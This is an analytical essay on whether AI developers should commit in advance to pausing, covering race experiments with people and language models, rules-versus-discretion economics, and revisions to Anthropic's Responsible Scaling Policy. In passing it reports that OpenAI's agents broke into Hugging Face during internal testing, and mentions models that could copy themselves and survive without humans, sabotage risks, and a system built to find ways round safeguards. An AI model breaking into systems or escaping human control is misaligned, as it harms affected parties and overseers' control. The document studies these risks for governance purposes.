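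A developer that pauses releases but continues training in private lengthens this lag. Its rivals see no new products, just as they would if it had stopped completely. A rival that responded by halting its own training might be far behind when releases resumed. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, no competitor could sensibly have treated that as an invitation to stop training. A company that wants others to match its pause has to stop something they can check, or let outsiders, such as evaluators, see its internal work.

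Holding back a release also gives rivals less to copy, which protects the developer's lead without doing anything to slow the developer itself.

In this version of the pacing model, an undeployed system poses no danger. That understates the risk of private training, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. If internal systems are dangerous too, a developer racing in secret takes on risk before it earns anything. This makes cheating less attractive, though the developer can also use those systems to speed up its research, which has the opposite effect. The pacing model includes neither effect. It also fixes the lag in advance, whereas a real company can decide how long to keep a system to itself.

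### How people behave in an imitation race

The firms in these models never miscalculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested what people do by having pairs of online participants play companies in a technology race. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. They saw each other's choice after each round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or the players split them equally if they tied.

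A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who finished behind faced none.

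The next table shows the expected earnings over nine rounds for players who always make the same choice, and how often participants actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both are always Safe | Each earns if both are always Unsafe | Always Unsafe earns against always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
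| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice for both players. At 60 and 90 percent, a pair that always plays Safe earns much more than a pair that always plays Unsafe, and neither player gains by switching to Unsafe throughout. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They could see every move their rival made, so transparency alone was not enough to restrain them.

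Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. A separate gambling task that measured each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices in the race either.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This gives some support to the idea that restraint can spread, but it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since both depend on everything that had happened in the race so far.

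The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe did not become more cautious when they were ahead. The experimenters also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. This evidence is too weak for a developer to rely on when predicting whether a trailing rival will take fewer risks if the leader pauses.

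### How language models play the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

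The models differed from the human players more than the averages show. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. The human players as a group used all eleven, while each model usually kept to a few. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and GPT-5-nano played one of three mostly safe patterns 95 percent of the time. A model whose average is close to the human one may therefore still play quite differently from people.

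Some models also reacted to the size of the risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe at low risk and hardly ever at high risk. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in what predicted its choices. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor for both.

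The models' choices depended heavily on instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models to play an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A language model's record in this game therefore reflects its prompt much more than any settled attitude to safety.

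It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Sensible-looking moves are therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing up its position.

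### From players to companies

Games like this can test whether people cooperate when they know the payoffs and see each other's moves. The human experiment makes it hard to assume that people will cooperate just because it pays. But the groups differed only in their level of risk. Every participant had a rival and a prize for winning, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused.

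The stakes also differed from those of a real race. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5. An unsafe player put nobody else's earnings at risk, whereas a company that falls behind can still suffer from a catastrophe that its rival causes. Real companies also have boards, investors and employees who may disagree about the danger, and the game had no equivalent of OpenAI's worry about losing researchers.

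The players also could not talk to each other or make promises. A player who wanted to stop taking risks could only choose Safe and hope that the other player would understand. The experimenters suggest adding commitments and coordinated slowdowns to later versions, which would test whether announcing a safe strategy in advance gets a better response than starting to follow it unannounced.

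## How does a promise made in advance differ from deciding at the time?

A promise to pause whenever a developer's leaders think pausing is best adds nothing, because they would pause in those cases anyway. Altman and Amodei have both given assurances of this kind, which depend on what they come to feel or believe about the danger.

A real promise to pause has a trigger, a condition that sets off the pause. Leaders who want to pause can do so whether or not the trigger has fired, so the promise matters only when it has fired and they would rather continue. A company that makes such a promise is therefore agreeing to do something it may later think is a mistake.

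One argument against committing in advance is that the leaders will know more when the moment comes. Economists had the same argument about whether central banks should follow a fixed rule or use their judgement. The economist Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that there had long been an obvious objection to the case for rules, which was that a central bank with discretion could always adopt a desirable policy anyway. He dated the answer to that objection to 1977.

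### Why leaders abandon good plans

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a policymaker who takes the best action at every moment can do worse than one who follows a rule, even if the policymaker understands the economy perfectly and never changes its goals. This happens because people base their earlier decisions on what they expect the policymaker to do later.

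Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up with houses it didn't want and pays for flood defences, even though each of its decisions was sensible at the time.

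In a simplified version of their proof, the value to society *V* depends on what people do early, *e*, and on the policy chosen later, *p*. A policymaker with discretion chooses *p* when *e* is already in the past, so it stops where

∂*V*/∂*p* = 0

The best rule also takes into account that people chose *e* with the later policy in mind:

∂*V*/∂*p* + (∂*V*/∂*e*)(d*e*/d*p*) = 0

The two choices agree only if the extra term is zero, meaning that people's early behaviour either doesn't respond to the later policy or doesn't matter. Otherwise the plan that is best when announced is time-inconsistent, which means that the policymaker will prefer to abandon it when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even when the policymaker isn't short-sighted. A later policymaker may weigh the whole future correctly and still have no reason to count the effect of its choice on decisions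 people have already made.

An AI developer can sign contracts, lease data centres and sell shares on the assumption that the next model will arrive on schedule, and each of these makes a pause more expensive. If its managers believed that a promised pause would really follow the trigger, they would take on fewer such obligations and start earlier on the safeguards that could make a pause unnecessary.

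Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, quantify the temptation to break a promise. In their model inflation does harm, but surprise inflation also brings some benefit, such as lower unemployment. Suppose the harm is half the square of the inflation rate, and each point of surprise inflation is worth 2. A central bank that promises zero inflation and keeps its word gets 0. If people believe the promise and the bank creates 2 percent inflation instead, it loses 2 and gains 4, for a net gain of 2. But people can work this out too, so they expect 2 percent. The bank then delivers 2 percent, nobody is surprised, and the result is a loss of 2. The bank therefore does better by keeping a promise of zero inflation than by deciding at the time. Breaking the promise would do better still, but only if people hadn't thought about the bank's incentives.

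### The same problem with a promised pause

Suppose a developer promises in year one to pause if a test shows that its models have reached a dangerous level. If people believe the promise, the company gains 3, because researchers who worry about safety join or stay, regulators give it more freedom, and rivals feel less pressure to cut corners. In year two, there is a one in four chance that the test shows this level. Pausing would then lose the company 10 in revenue and competitive position, and its leaders value the added safety at 4, so pausing would leave them 6 worse off. These numbers are illustrative.

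| | Gain in year one | Result in year two if the trigger fires | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People believe the promise, and the company breaks it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| People believe the promise, and the company has to keep it | 3 | −6 | 1.5 |
| Nobody believes the promise, and the company continues | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In year one the company would want to commit itself to pausing, since a binding promise is worth 1.5 to it and no binding promise is worth 0. Once the trigger fires, it already has the gain of 3, and pausing would only lose it 6. Researchers, regulators and rivals can foresee this, so the company ends up in the bottom row unless something holds it to its promise.

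The company could still lose some of the trust it gains, since researchers can resign and regulators can change their minds. If the company would lose more than 6 by breaking the promise, it would keep it. But it would refuse to make the promise at all if the trigger were more likely than not to fire, because its expected loss would then exceed 3. It would refuse even though the public might value the pause at far more than the 4 that the leaders count.

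If a company leaves open whether it will pause, people still predict what it will do and treat it accordingly. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1981) describe discretion as the kind of rule that gives no guarantee about future behaviour.

### When a fixed rule beats discretion

The example above assumes that everyone knows in advance when a pause is right. In practice a rule can get this wrong, which is the argument for discretion. A short calculation compares the two kinds of mistake.

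Let the ideal delay be *m* + *u* months. A promise can specify *m*, because it follows from facts anyone can observe. It can't specify *u*, a surprise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The leaders see the surprise when it comes, but they want a delay *b* months shorter than the ideal. Suppose the harm from a wrong delay is the square of the error, so that an error of four months is four times as bad as an error of two.

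A rule sets the delay at *m*. Its error is *u*, and the average of *u*² is σ². Leaders with discretion set the delay at *m* + *u* − *b*. Their error is always *b*, so the harm is *b*². The rule is therefore better when

*b* > σ

If leaders want to stop four months too early and surprises have a standard deviation of three months, the loss is 16 under discretion and 9 under the rule. If they want to stop only two months too early, the loss under discretion is 4, and discretion is the better choice.

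*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) lists reasons why a firm may take a technology further than society wants. The firm may ignore the harm to other people, keep an unusually large share of the gains, or be caught in an arms race. All three apply to AI developers and would increase the bias *b*. So would a stock offering, since new shareholders lose money if the company stops. The bias may also grow as the trigger approaches, because by then the company has more revenue at stake and can see exactly who would overtake it.

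Fast-changing science makes σ large. Nobody knows, for example, how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge has to cut the final model's hazard about 57-fold to bring it under a fixed ceiling. That takes at least 17 months with all of a lab's compute on safety research, and twice as long if the research is half as productive as Gan assumes. A company that promised a fixed number of months could be wrong by more than a year.

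Surprises favour discretion only if the leaders can recognise them. Suppose σ is 5 months, but even at the time the leaders miss part of the surprise, and the part they miss has a standard deviation of 4 months. The expected loss from discretion is then *b*² + 16. With a bias *b* of 4 months this is 32, compared with 25 for the rule, so the rule does better even though *b* is smaller than σ. People who defend discretion because the science is uncertain should therefore explain what the leaders will know later that they don't know now.

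Leaders who know that four months will be added to whatever delay they choose will name a delay four months shorter than they otherwise would. An addition meant to cancel their bias while keeping the benefit of their knowledge would therefore have no effect.

Discretion can be limited without being removed, although the formula makes the choice look like one between a rule and full discretion. In the model in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005), the central bank knows things the public doesn't, and the best arrangement is a legal cap on inflation with freedom below it. The bank should have less freedom as its temptation to inflate grows relative to the importance of what it privately knows, and none if the temptation is severe and the private knowledge unimportant.

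### A minimum that leaders can extend

For a pause, the equivalent of an inflation cap is a minimum length. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out the theory for a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend. The person doesn't yet know how much they will really need to spend, and nobody else will be able to check later. The paper treats the earlier self as an employer who sets limits, and the later self as an employee who knows more but is biased towards spending. Under fairly general conditions, the best limit is a minimum amount of saving, with complete freedom to save more.

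Suppose the ideal pause is equally likely to be 5 or 11 months, so the average is 8 months and the standard deviation is 3. The table gives illustrative average squared errors for a fixed pause of 8 months, full discretion, and a minimum of 5 months that the leaders may extend.

| Leaders' bias | Fixed pause of 8 months | Discretion | Minimum of 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 9 | 4 | 2 |
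| 3 months | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 months | 9 | 25 | 12.5 |

Suppose leaders are biased towards a pause four months shorter than the one they know is right. If five months is right, they would like to stop for one, but the minimum holds them to five. If 11 months is right, they stop for seven, which is too short but better than the five that the promise requires. The minimum does well because it rules out only pauses that could never be right. The shortest ideal pause is five months, so someone who asks for one month is showing a bias, whatever they know.

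Amador and colleagues show that the best minimum is usually high enough to also forbid some choices that would occasionally have been right. It rises as the temptation gets stronger. In the example, if the bias is five months, the minimum should rise from 5 to 8 months. The leaders will then never pause for longer than the minimum, so it works as a fixed rule.

However, a simple minimum is not best for every distribution of possible needs. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, also corrected two of the original paper's propositions and showed that the best arrangement can include a purely wasteful penalty, even when there are only two possible situations. A developer could do something similar by allowing itself a pause shorter than the promised minimum only if it accepted a penalty for doing so.

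### Paying to get out

An escape clause is a stated condition under which a promise no longer binds. A biased leadership will use it every time if doing so has no downside for them. A downside forces leaders to ask whether their reason is good enough.

Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the ideal pause is 8 months but the leaders would prefer 4. In the tenth, the alarm turns out to be false and everybody agrees that no pause was necessary. The leaders' loss is the square of the difference, in months, between the actual pause and the one they want. Staying paused for 8 months gives them a loss of 16 in an ordinary case and 64 in a false alarm.

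If escaping the promise costs the leaders 30, they will escape only in a false alarm. The average harm would be 6.4 under a strict promise and 14.4 under discretion. With the escape clause, the pause is always the right length and the only harm is the penalty, which averages 3 if the money is wasted and nothing if it goes to something useful. The penalty has to be between 16 and 64, because the leaders would always escape if it were lower and never escape if it were higher.

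Monetary economists describe a similar arrangement, in which a government appoints a central banker who is tougher on inflation than it is, but keeps the right to dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. In normal times, that loss outweighs the benefit of dismissal. After an extreme shock it would not, so the banker gives way to the government to avoid dismissal.

Trade agreements also use this structure. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must have the circumstances verified before they can exceed it. A developer would similarly have to prove its case to someone else before departing from its promise. Requiring proof has an advantage over a fine, because a rich company can pay a fine whatever its reason, but would find it much harder to prove its case if the reason were bad.

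Any escape clause can weaken trust before anyone uses it. If people expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate, the rate becomes more expensive to defend, and the government may abandon it when it would otherwise have kept it. Similarly, if researchers and rivals expect a developer to use its escape clause, they will put little trust in its promise to pause, so the developer has little to lose by using the clause.

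### Limits that move with the evidence

A promise can also depend on what people learn later. In the example with ideal pauses of 5 and 11 months, suppose a public test correctly identifies the ideal pause five times out of six. The promise could then require a pause of 6 months if the test indicates 5, and 10 months if it indicates 11. This would reduce the average harm from 9 to 5 without giving the leaders any discretion.

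Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove a strong result about limits like this. In their model, a firm develops a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful, and it can't undo what it has developed. The firm and its regulator learn about the technology both as it advances and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator, and its interests lead it to accept more risk than society would.

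The regulator's best policy is to work out at each date how far it would take the technology itself, given its evidence, and to forbid the firm from going further. Below this moving cap, the firm is free to choose how far to go, and is neither taxed nor rewarded for its choice. No other policy guarantees the regulator a better outcome under the worst combination of what the firm might know and want.

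Letting the firm choose freely below the cap is useful because if a firm that is more willing to take risks than the regulator still holds back, it has probably seen bad news that would make the regulator hold back too. The cap protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to satisfy a regulator with the same belief. They think this pattern is natural when harms are rare and extreme, because a technology that could cause a catastrophe looks safe until one happens.

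When the technology has a finite number of levels, this policy is also the only time-consistent one among those with the best guarantee. The regulator never wants to replace it, since the cap at each date is the one it would choose then anyway. The regulator has reasons to go back on other policies. For example, a firm might stop early to obtain gentler rules later.

Revising the limit over time seems to solve the problem of commitment, but only for a regulator that wants what society wants. A company that revises its own limit will bring its own bias to every revision. If that bias is four months each time, the revisions amount to leaving the pause to the company's judgement. To get the benefit, a developer would have to let an outsider adjust the limit, or set a formula in advance for how the limit changes with the evidence.

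A company's promise also has to specify what stays fixed as the evidence changes. Gan points out that a ceiling on monthly hazard fixes the danger but not the length of the delay, while a fixed division of compute sets the dates and lets the danger vary. A company may want to promise both low risk and a limited delay, but in Gan's scenario, where development may take at most 30 months, no company can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. A company that makes both should therefore say which takes priority if the research is less productive than expected.

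### How a promise affects rivals before the trigger fires

A promise to pause may change what a developer's rivals do, as well as what the developer does. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that binding yourself can change what your opponent does, provided the opponent knows about it. If you visibly give up an option, the other side has to choose its best response to the options you have left.

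In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if A promises to pause whatever happens and B believes it, B races, because racing alone gives it 5 and a joint pause gives it 0. The promise only makes things worse for A. But if A binds itself to do whatever B does, B has to choose between pausing together for 0 and racing together for −4.5, so it pauses.

A could not achieve this by deciding at the time. Once B had paused, A would do better to race, and B knows that. So the promise changes B's behaviour only if it would stop A from racing even when A would rather race.

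In the stag hunt, where neither side wants to break a joint pause, A only has to convince B that A will pause. Companies that disagree about which game they are playing will also disagree about how binding a promise has to be.

A promise to pause starts to affect rivals as soon as they believe it, which could be years before anything triggers the pause. They can build up safety work, plan for a shared stop and tell their investors to expect one. If the developer decides at the time, rivals learn about a pause when it happens or later, and by then they may have committed themselves to racing. But a rival that would rather win than cooperate also gains from knowing when a competitor will have to stop. It can save money until then and use the pause to overtake. An unconditional promise helps such a rival more than one that depends on what the rival does.

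### Can leaders sincerely intend to stop?

Researchers who join a company because of its promise are relying on its leaders' intentions, and Kavka (1983) described a problem with intentions in *The Toxin Puzzle*. He imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account in the morning, and you may then change your mind about drinking it.

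Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink it. It is hard to see how you could intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do, so you may be unable to earn the money even though you would gladly be ill for a day to get it.

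The puzzle grew out of Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence, where a country threatens a retaliation that it might have no reason to carry out after an attack. A promised pause has the same structure when a company's leaders expect that they will prefer to continue when the time comes to stop. The company earns trust now for intending to stop later, but by then it will already have received that trust. Leaders who are honest with themselves may find that they can't sincerely intend to stop. If they make the promise anyway, they are either bluffing or misjudging how they will act.

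Some philosophers reply that it is rational to drink the toxin. They argue that a person who adopts a worthwhile plan and sticks to it ends up richer than one who reconsiders at every step, so having the plan is a reason to carry it out. A leader who thought like this could sincerely promise to pause. But outsiders can't see how a leader reasons, and the leader may have left by the time the condition for pausing is met.

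A company is in a better position than the person with the toxin, because the danger will itself be a reason to stop, though not always a sufficient one. The company can also arrange for breaking the promise to be worse for it than keeping it. Its leaders would then have an ordinary reason to stop when the time came, and so would have no difficulty intending to stop.

### The case for leaving it to judgement

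A supporter of discretion can accept the theory but dispute the size of the numbers. If Amodei is right that models in 2023 couldn't yet do most of the things that make them worth studying, a promise written that year had to set conditions for systems nobody had seen. If the ideal delay has a standard deviation of twelve months, a fixed rule does better than discretion only when the leaders' bias is more than twelve months.

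Rules that require a pause when none is needed are also hard to keep. If a badly designed test sets off the trigger, the company's leaders, staff and outside experts may all agree to ignore it, and people will take the company's next promise less seriously. A very strict promise may therefore commit a company less than a modest one it will keep.

A company that keeps its discretion can also commit later, when people understand the danger better. Withdrawing a promise does more damage, because it disappoints everyone who relied on it. But a company that waits gets none of the trust that an early promise would earn, and its bias against pausing may grow faster than its knowledge. It is easier to agree to a pause while nobody knows how much revenue will be at stake.

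The argument from uncertainty also supports only one of the two conditions discretion requires, that the leaders will know more when the time comes. They must also act on that knowledge instead of on what the company stands to lose. Amodei's statement that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission many times is some evidence that they would. But outsiders have no good way to measure *b*, and the people who know most about it are the ones asking for discretion.

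Outsiders who don't know whether a company's leaders are biased can still work out whether to ask for a minimum pause. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the alarm is false and no pause is needed, and that otherwise the ideal pause is again 5 or 11 months with equal chances. If the leaders are unbiased, discretion leads to no loss, while a 5-month minimum leads to an average loss of 2.5 because of the false alarms. If they have a bias of four months, the average loss is 14.4 with discretion and 9.7 with the minimum. Outsiders should therefore prefer the minimum if the chance that the leaders have this bias is above about 35 percent.

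## What became of the pause commitments developers have made?

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026. The company publishes each version of the policy that contained the promise, so outsiders can see how the wording changed.

### The promise and its early revisions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out levels of danger that its models might reach, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the protections each level would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

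The pause had no fixed length, since it would end when the protections were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to guess in 2023 how many months of safety work a future model would need. But Anthropic also judged for itself when a pause should begin and when it could end.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times.

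| Version | Date | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its protections fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | It keeps the promise, but replaces fixed tests with a broader judgement of how close a model is to danger |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | It no longer has to protect its models against theft by certain insiders |
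| 3.0 | February 2026 | It drops the unilateral promise and adds promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | It adds that it may pause in other cases too, and redefines the main trigger |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the board, gains a say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | It revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
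| 3.4 | July 2026 | It narrows the main trigger |

Until 2026, the revisions kept the promise but gave Anthropic more say over whether its condition had been met. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have triggered stronger protections under version 1.0, but only more testing under version 2.0. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for the stronger protections. It gave up fixed tests because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and because a fixed test might miss a new danger or be stricter than necessary.

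Two of the changes in version 2.0 followed breaches of version 1.0. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to leave the required safety margin. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and stopped requiring a specific margin because nobody could yet calculate one with confidence. Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself and judged that they had posed minimal risk. Its reasons for the changes may well be good, since rushed tests tend to be worse. But when a company breaks its own rule and then loosens it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a bad rule or excusing itself.

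The timing of version 2.2 raises the same doubt. Eight days before Anthropic first brought its ASL-3 protections into force, it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders compromised by a foreign state, from stealing a model. It argued, reasonably, that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which they could do without stealing anything.

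### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, for example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a powerful state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that its own staff couldn't misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace.

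Anthropic replaced the duty to stop with several duties to explain itself. It must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and state in it whether it thinks their benefits justify their risks. It also promised to admit when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if that risk looks small next to the risk from rivals' models.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve these reports. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on the danger that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must then describe how its protections compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

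This is a little like an escape clause that requires proof, but everyone who judges the proof is part of Anthropic's own governance. Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers what it calls a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. The reviewer can publish objections but can't block anything.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a list of public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build a system that finds ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A developer can evidently act on a goal even when there is no penalty for missing it. But this goal didn't require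 Anthropic to delay a product, so meeting it is weak evidence of how the company would treat one that did.

### What Anthropic still promises about its competitors

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay. An appendix to version 3.0 contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them can require a pause, but only for "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

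| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make this argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
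| A competitor is close behind and can't make this argument | No promise to delay |
| The evidence is too thin to tell | To use its best judgement |

The remaining promise is easier to trigger but requires less. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better protection, and could match the protection for no more than the competitor spent, it will make a significant effort to do so. It says it won't necessarily delay anything for this.

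These conditions do not cover the case that makes a lone pause difficult, where a less careful rival is close behind. One such rival is enough to cancel both promises to delay. If Anthropic had four close competitors, for example, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of showing strong evidence of safety, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41 percent. Stopping alone can still lower the total risk when a careless rival is near, if the pause is short or the developer is not much safer than its rivals to begin with. Anthropic has left the decision in those cases to its leaders.

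The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead is useful but probably won't last long, because it ends when Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant, and leads among American developers are short. Outsiders would also find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken the promise, because it depends on what the company believes about other laboratories' unreleased models.

A rival's pause doesn't trigger any of these promises. If competitors can demonstrate that their models are safe, Anthropic has to match their protections, but it doesn't have to respond if they stop training. OpenAI's partial halt in August 2026 therefore created no obligation for Anthropic under this policy.

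#### What changed after February

Anthropic has kept the wording of all three promises since version 3.0. In version 3.1, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It presented this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The addition doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, but it makes clear that the appendix isn't a complete list of the cases in which Anthropic might pause.

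The definition of a highly capable model has changed more. In February, it was a model that could compress two years of the AI progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is a lower bar, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. Since April, Anthropic has said it means the speed of progress. It has also extended the definition to any model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost.

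In July, Anthropic narrowed the test based on speed. Under the April wording, Anthropic compared the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The current pace must now also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much.

Suppose progress once ran at 1 unit a year and would now have slowed to half a unit without AI's help. If AI brings it back to 1, that doubling could have met the April threshold. Under the July wording, the pace has to reach 2. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress may not accelerate if AI only offsets a slowdown. That distinction is sensible, but the change also means that AI could account for half of the field's progress without triggering either promise to delay, as long as the company still needs its researchers.

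A version of Anthropic's policy page last updated on 2 December 2026 still lists version 3.4 as the newest.

### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended version 3.0 in a personal capacity on the day it came out. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from what had seemed to be hard commitments, but thought they had misread the policy to some extent. Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

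The first of his three reasons for the change was that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policy. This fits what Anthropic has written about the policy's purposes. In 2024 it said it wanted to offer an example for other companies to draw on, and in 2026 it counted the pressure to finish safety work on time among the policy's successes. A threat to pause can create that pressure without the company ever pausing, because staff who expect a delay have a reason to finish the safeguards early. But the threat works only if staff believe it, so a pause can be essential to the plan without being one of its goals.

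Karnofsky's second reason was that regulation had not followed. A promise to pause alone makes more sense as a stopgap than as a permanent arrangement, because a law could later hold every competitor to the same rule and remove the disadvantage of keeping the promise. His point holds for a shared duty to pause, though not for regulation in general. GovAI describes company frameworks like the RSP as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But California's law, for example, mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report on risks, and doesn't set a level of danger at which they must all stop.

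His third reason was that the old rule rewarded the company for not declaring that its models had crossed a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a real crossing would harm the company by 10, while a false alarm would harm it by 2 through unnecessary safeguards. The company should then declare a crossing once it thinks the chance of one is above 17 percent. If declaring also means a pause that harms the company by 6, it will wait until the chance is above 67 percent, so the pause makes it slower to admit danger even if nobody lies.

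Anthropic's records suggest that this was a real problem. Two weeks before it released version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted in the same update that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold. Since these reports don't depend on declaring a crossing, there is much less temptation to deny one.

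But version 3.0 only partly removes the temptation. Anthropic can still be obliged to delay if it calls a model highly capable, and the July revision made it harder for a model to qualify as highly capable. A company could also address the temptation by keeping the promise and letting someone else decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

#### What the critics said

Critics objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. If so, readers could reasonably take it that way, especially since the policy's opening lines used the word "commitment". Close readers could have found the warning that Anthropic might revise its commitments, but that warning doesn't cancel an impression the company's staff helped to create.

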